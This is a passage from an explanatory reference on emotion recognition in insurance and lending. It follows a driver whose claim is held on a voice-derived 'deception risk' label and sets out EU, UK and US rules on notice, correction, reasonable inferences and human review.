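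One remedy is to mark as inferred everything a program writes after reading an inferred field, until a person cites separate evidence. This will sometimes mark harmless text, but it works even if the program doesn't record its sources.

An auditor can test the block with a dummy claim by changing the stress score from 0.1 to 0.9 and checking whether the decision changes. The auditor should repeat the test with an expired record, with a retracted record, and with the score mentioned only in the notes. If the decision changes in any of these tests, the inference is still reaching the payment engine.

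### What the records cost

The full record contains much more about the driver than the bare label does, including her worries about work and a link to a recording of her voice. Deleting the recording protects her privacy, but then she cannot ask anyone to check the score against it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording in one restricted place until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, and to send other systems only the short record. This can greatly reduce what those systems see. HabitusMem's records have a median length of 515 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31,855 for the full history.

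Tracking validity also takes computing power and engineering work. Over 100 updates and 300 questions, Wang and colleagues' system made 400 extra calls to a language model, while the other methods made 100 or none. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the methods it was compared with. For most insurers, the larger expense would probably be changing old claims software that can store a label but not its source. They could start with the fields whose values can lead to a delayed or refused payment.

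A detailed record can also make a worthless measure look credible. The stress test that Yawer, Liss and Berisha found unrepeatable could have had a complete provenance record, with an accurate time, model version and confidence value for every score, and the record still would not show whether the scores measured stress. The insurer should therefore not store any inference without evidence in its "calibrated against" line. If a handler can use the score during the call, for example as a prompt to ask whether the caller needs help, the insurer does not need to store it.

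## Notice, correction and legal limits

A careful record protects the driver only if she can see it and act on it. When she learns that her claim is on hold, she may want to know whether software analysed her voice, what the result was, who received it, whether she can have it corrected, and whether a person will review the claim. The answers depend on where she lives. Suppose it is December 2026, she lives in Leeds, and insurers treat drivers in Lyon and Los Angeles the same way her insurer treats her.

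### Banned, high-risk or neither

Of the three places, only the EU has a general AI law that regulates emotion recognition by name. The AI Act defines it as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. That data can come from a person's voice, face, heartbeat or typing rhythm, and it need not identify the person.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count the way someone types as biometric data, but not the content of the text. The rules on emotion recognition therefore cover a model that infers stress from the driver's voice, but not a model that infers it from her written claim, nor an AI assistant that saves notes about a typed conversation. *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024), from the American privacy group EPIC, list text among the sources that emotion recognition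 uses, so the legal definition does not cover all of the technology.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not from tracking its customers' emotions. An insurer could therefore break the law by running the voice model on the handler's speech, but the ban doesn't cover running it on the driver's.

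Lawmakers doubted the science in both settings. *Recital 44*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria Barrett and colleagues used for faces. The ban covers only work and education partly because employers and schools have so much power over people. A driver who needs the insurer's money to replace a car is also in a weak position, which is a good argument for extending the ban to insurance claims. But a ban on all customer uses would also stop a company from using emotion recognition to transfer an angry caller from a chatbot to a person.

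Outside the ban, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers will have to test its accuracy, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for this category is 2 December 2027 (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026).

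Applying the draft guidelines to the uses in insurance and lending gives these results:

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Detecting anger in claims handlers' voices | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| Detecting stress in a motor claimant's voice | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| Looking for signs of lying in a written motor claim | Neither |
| Pricing life or health insurance from a customer's voice | High-risk, as emotion recognition and as insurance pricing |
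| Analysing an applicant's face to assess creditworthiness | High-risk, as emotion recognition and as credit assessment |
| Predicting default from the text of a loan request | High-risk, as credit assessment |
| Analysing that text mainly to detect fraud | Neither |

Motor insurance and claims handling are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so whether the second row is covered depends entirely on the use of voice. The last two rows could describe almost identical software. The European Commission would exempt a system whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud, even if a lender then uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A text model would therefore be covered if its vendor sold it as a test of "willingness to repay", but might not be if the vendor sold it as a fraud detector.

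Stress is another uncertain case, because the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The draft guidelines also leave out systems that monitor police officers' stress for health and safety. A voice vendor might argue that it measures only a physical state. That argument is weak once the claims system turns stress into "deception risk", because under the guidelines, linked systems would be assessed as a whole if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

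A use of AI that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk can still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that other laws, including the GDPR, still apply.

### Was I read?

The insurer in Lyon should tell the driver that it uses emotion recognition. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting crime, and an insurer might try to rely on that exemption when it uses the system to detect fraud. The GDPR separately requires the insurer to explain what it uses her data for.

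The driver in Leeds has to rely on the UK GDPR, the version of the law that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The UK GDPR also requires the insurer to explain how it uses her data, but she would hardly learn from a message about recording calls "for training or monitoring" that software is judging her honesty.

In 2022, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations about emotion recognition but did not ban it. The ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022) said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO had not seen any emotion AI develop in a way that met data protection requirements. Its later guidance covers biometric recognition systems but not systems that classify people (ICO's *About this guidance*). Its June 2025 strategy listed emotion inference among emerging risks,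 according to Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO*.

The Los Angeles driver may have the strongest right at this stage. California's penal code requires a person's written consent before anyone uses voice stress patterns to judge whether that person's statements are true. An insurer could not meet this requirement with a recorded message. It could argue that its product detects "risk" and not lies, but a field called "deception risk" would make that argument difficult.

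Rules elsewhere in the United States vary by state and by who is listening:

- The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, on workers and applicants. It does not protect customers.
- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. A recording is not necessarily a voiceprint, and the law exempts many financial institutions.
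- In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It expects insurers to have procedures for telling affected customers that they use AI, including in claims. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it.

### What did it conclude, and who received it?

The drivers in Leeds and Lyon can ask for a copy of their personal data, which the insurer normally has to provide within a month. An inference about an identifiable person is personal data, so the copy should include the stress score and the label. If the insurer used them in a solely automated decision, it must also explain how. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, described in the credit section, sets the standard for that explanation in the EU.

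They can also ask who received the data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person can generally demand the actual names of recipients, not just categories such as "business partners". England's High Court took a similar view in 2024. The driver can then write to the fraud register and to every company that read the entry.

In the United States, a person's rights depend on the kind of decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's scoring system is not specific enough. But the official commentary does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender could list "facial expression during interview" without mentioning that the system inferred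 fear.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports from companies that collect information about consumers for others to use. If such a report leads a business to refuse credit, or an insurer to refuse cover or charge more, the business or insurer must tell the customer and name the company that supplied the report. The customer can then get her file and learn who received reports about her, usually over the past year. The supplier does not have to include risk scores in the file, and credit scores have their own disclosure rules.

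None of this helps much with a motor claim that is on hold. In insurance, the Act's notice duty applies to underwriting, meaning decisions about cover and price. An insurer's report of its own dealings with a customer is also generally outside the Act. If the label reaches a shared register and another insurer uses it to raise her premium, the Act may apply for the first time. By then, the insurer that created the label may no longer know why it did so. A separate California insurance privacy law lets customers see and correct their records, but it excludes information gathered for a claim.

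### Can I have it corrected?

The GDPR and its UK version require personal data to be accurate, up to date where necessary, and suitable for the purpose. A person can have inaccurate data corrected, and the organisation must normally pass the correction on to everyone who received the data. She can require the organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks a disputed entry. This may be the quickest remedy for the driver, because the payment rule should not use the label during the check.

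Correcting an inference about her own mind is much harder than correcting an address. What she would have to show depends on what the record claims:

| Claim in the record | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Listeners would probably describe this caller as stressed | Listeners who hear the recording and mostly disagree |
| The caller was stressed | Her own account, which the insurer may not believe |
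| The caller is a high deception risk | Fraud rates among people with the same label, which only the insurer can calculate |

Camera footage of the van would show that her account was true, but it would not disprove the third claim. A dry day doesn't make a forecast of a 30% chance of rain wrong. Of the flagged callers in the earlier example, 7.2% were committing fraud and the rest were honest, so the estimate can be correct even though she was honest. The mistake is calling 7.2% "high" when the rate for all claimants is 5%, and she can't discover that from her own file.

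The Court of Justice considered a related problem in *Nowak* (2017), under the law that preceded the GDPR. A trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. He could use it if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments failed to record the examiner's actual assessment.

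If a court treated the voice model like the examiner, it might refuse to reconsider the model's assessment. Even then, the driver should win, because the model produced a score for stress and the claims system incorrectly recorded it as "high deception risk."

The UK regulator's guidance on opinions leads to a similar result. It is difficult to call an opinion inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is. This creates an awkward incentive, because the full record in the previous section would be much harder to correct than the bare label. The full record claims only that listeners would probably call her stressed. The right to accuracy is not enough, since an accurate record can still support a bad decision.

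She can, however, ask the insurer for its evidence. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply with its principles, including accuracy. She could usefully ask what the model measured, what the insurer tested it against, and how often people with the label turned out to be committing fraud. If the insurer has never calculated this last figure, it will struggle to justify the word "high".

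American credit reporting law provides a more direct remedy. If a consumer disputes an item in her file, the reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. Nobody can verify what she felt during a call in March, so on a literal reading the company should delete the item. In practice, these companies often "verify" an item by asking whoever supplied it. The insurer could confirm that the label is in its file without showing that the label is accurate.

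Both systems also let her add a statement in some circumstances. A claims handler may read it, but it will not affect a payment rule that searches for "high deception risk".

These GDPR rights could change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the European Union announced the member states' position on simplifying EU digital law, including data protection (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but it still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

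### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way around the problem of proof in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law gives people more control over the data that goes into an analysis than over the conclusions that come out. Their proposed right would apply to inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but still used in important decisions. Before using one, the organisation would have to explain:

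1. why this data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference without having to prove what they felt. In the driver's case, the insurer would have to explain why a voice is a fair basis for judging honesty, why stress is relevant to whether a van hit her car, and why anyone should rely on a flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.47.

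The GDPR already requires fairness, accountability and, for high-risk processing, an impact assessment. But an organisation normally keeps the assessment to itself, so the person affected may never see it. A right to the justification would let her find its weaknesses. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, which partly covers the third question. But the instructions go to the insurer, and the requirement may not apply to systems that read text.

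Companies will also object that the explanation would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. An insurer can publish error rates without publishing the model, and it can give sensitive details to a regulator or court. Fraudsters would learn little from hearing that 93% of flagged claimants are honest, and the insurer need not publish the list of exact vocal features, which might help them.

A harder objection is that regulators may disagree about what is "reasonable". The third question can be answered by measurement, but the first two require moral judgement. Some people will think it unfair for a lender to use a divorce mentioned in a loan request, even if it predicts default, while others will think it unfair to ignore the divorce and charge everyone more. A court can decide such cases, but companies would have little certainty until it had decided several. Regulators could reduce this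 uncertainty by publishing examples, as the European Commission has done for high-risk systems.

The right would also leave some individual mistakes in place. Suppose a much better test correctly identifies 95% of honest claimants. Using it might be reasonable, but it would still flag one honest person in 20. Even when the inference is reasonable, those people need a fair review of the decision, where they can show that the general pattern does not fit their case.

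### Can a human decide again?

The GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and this can cover a score such as SCHUFA's. The prohibition has exceptions, but when a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the general prohibition on such decisions with rules that permit most of them, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

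Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data. It is unclear whether a stress score falls into one of these categories. Häuselmann and colleagues point out in *EU law and emotion data* that the GDPR does not explicitly list emotion data as a special category. A company that calls its score a sign of emotional state might face fewer restrictions than one that calls the same score a sign of an anxiety disorder.

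A hold on the Leeds driver's claim may well be significant enough to count. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud as an example and mentions the denial of insurance. It also distinguishes simple rules from systems that evaluate someone. The insurer might argue that its payment rule only applies an instruction that a person wrote, like a shop's rule about which cards it accepts, but the voice model evaluates the driver before that rule runs.

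The draft also explains that human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the training to understand the system's limits, the authority to change the outcome, and the relevant data behind it. The reviewer must consider every case before the decision takes effect. Random spot checks are not enough, and a review two weeks after an automatic hold comes too late to make the hold a human decision.

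The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, the ICO still described its final guidance as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

US federal law gives people no general right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. California adopted rules in 2025 that give people some rights over automated decisions about matters such as lending, jobs and housing, and compliance is required from 1 January 2027. The list of covered matters does not include insurance claims.

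Even where the driver has a right to human review, its value depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who opens the file and finds only "Deception risk: high" has no evidence with which to disagree. Take the 3,890 flagged claims from earlier, of which 280 are fraudulent, and compare three kinds of reviewer:

| What the reviewer uses | Fraudulent claims still held | Honest claims still held | Share of held claims that are fraudulent |
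|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label, releasing half the claims at random | 140 | 1,805 | 7% |
| The sound of the call, judging lies as well as people usually do | 132 | 1,408 | 9% |
| Documents and the claimant's answers, judging correctly 80% of the time | 224 | 722 | 24% |

The first reviewer releases half of the honest claimants, which is no better than chance. The second reviewer's figures are the human lie-detection rates from the start of this reference. They are probably too generous, because the tense voice that misled the model may also mislead a listener. The third reviewer's 80% is invented, but the improvement comes from new evidence about the claim, which the other two don't have. This reviewer still holds 722 honest claims, so the driver also needs a deadline and a way to appeal.

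Seeing the label can worsen even a well-informed reviewer's judgment, as may have happened to the staff in Michigan who followed up the computer's flags. It is safer for the reviewer to examine the claim and write down a provisional decision before seeing the flag. If the flag changes that decision, the reviewer has to explain why.

An insurer can measure how much the label influences reviewers by using settled claims that it knows to be honest. It removes the original labels, adds "high deception risk" to a random half, and asks reviewers which claims they would hold. If they would hold 30% of the labelled files and 10% of the others, the label alone causes them to hold 20 more honest claims in every 100 labelled.
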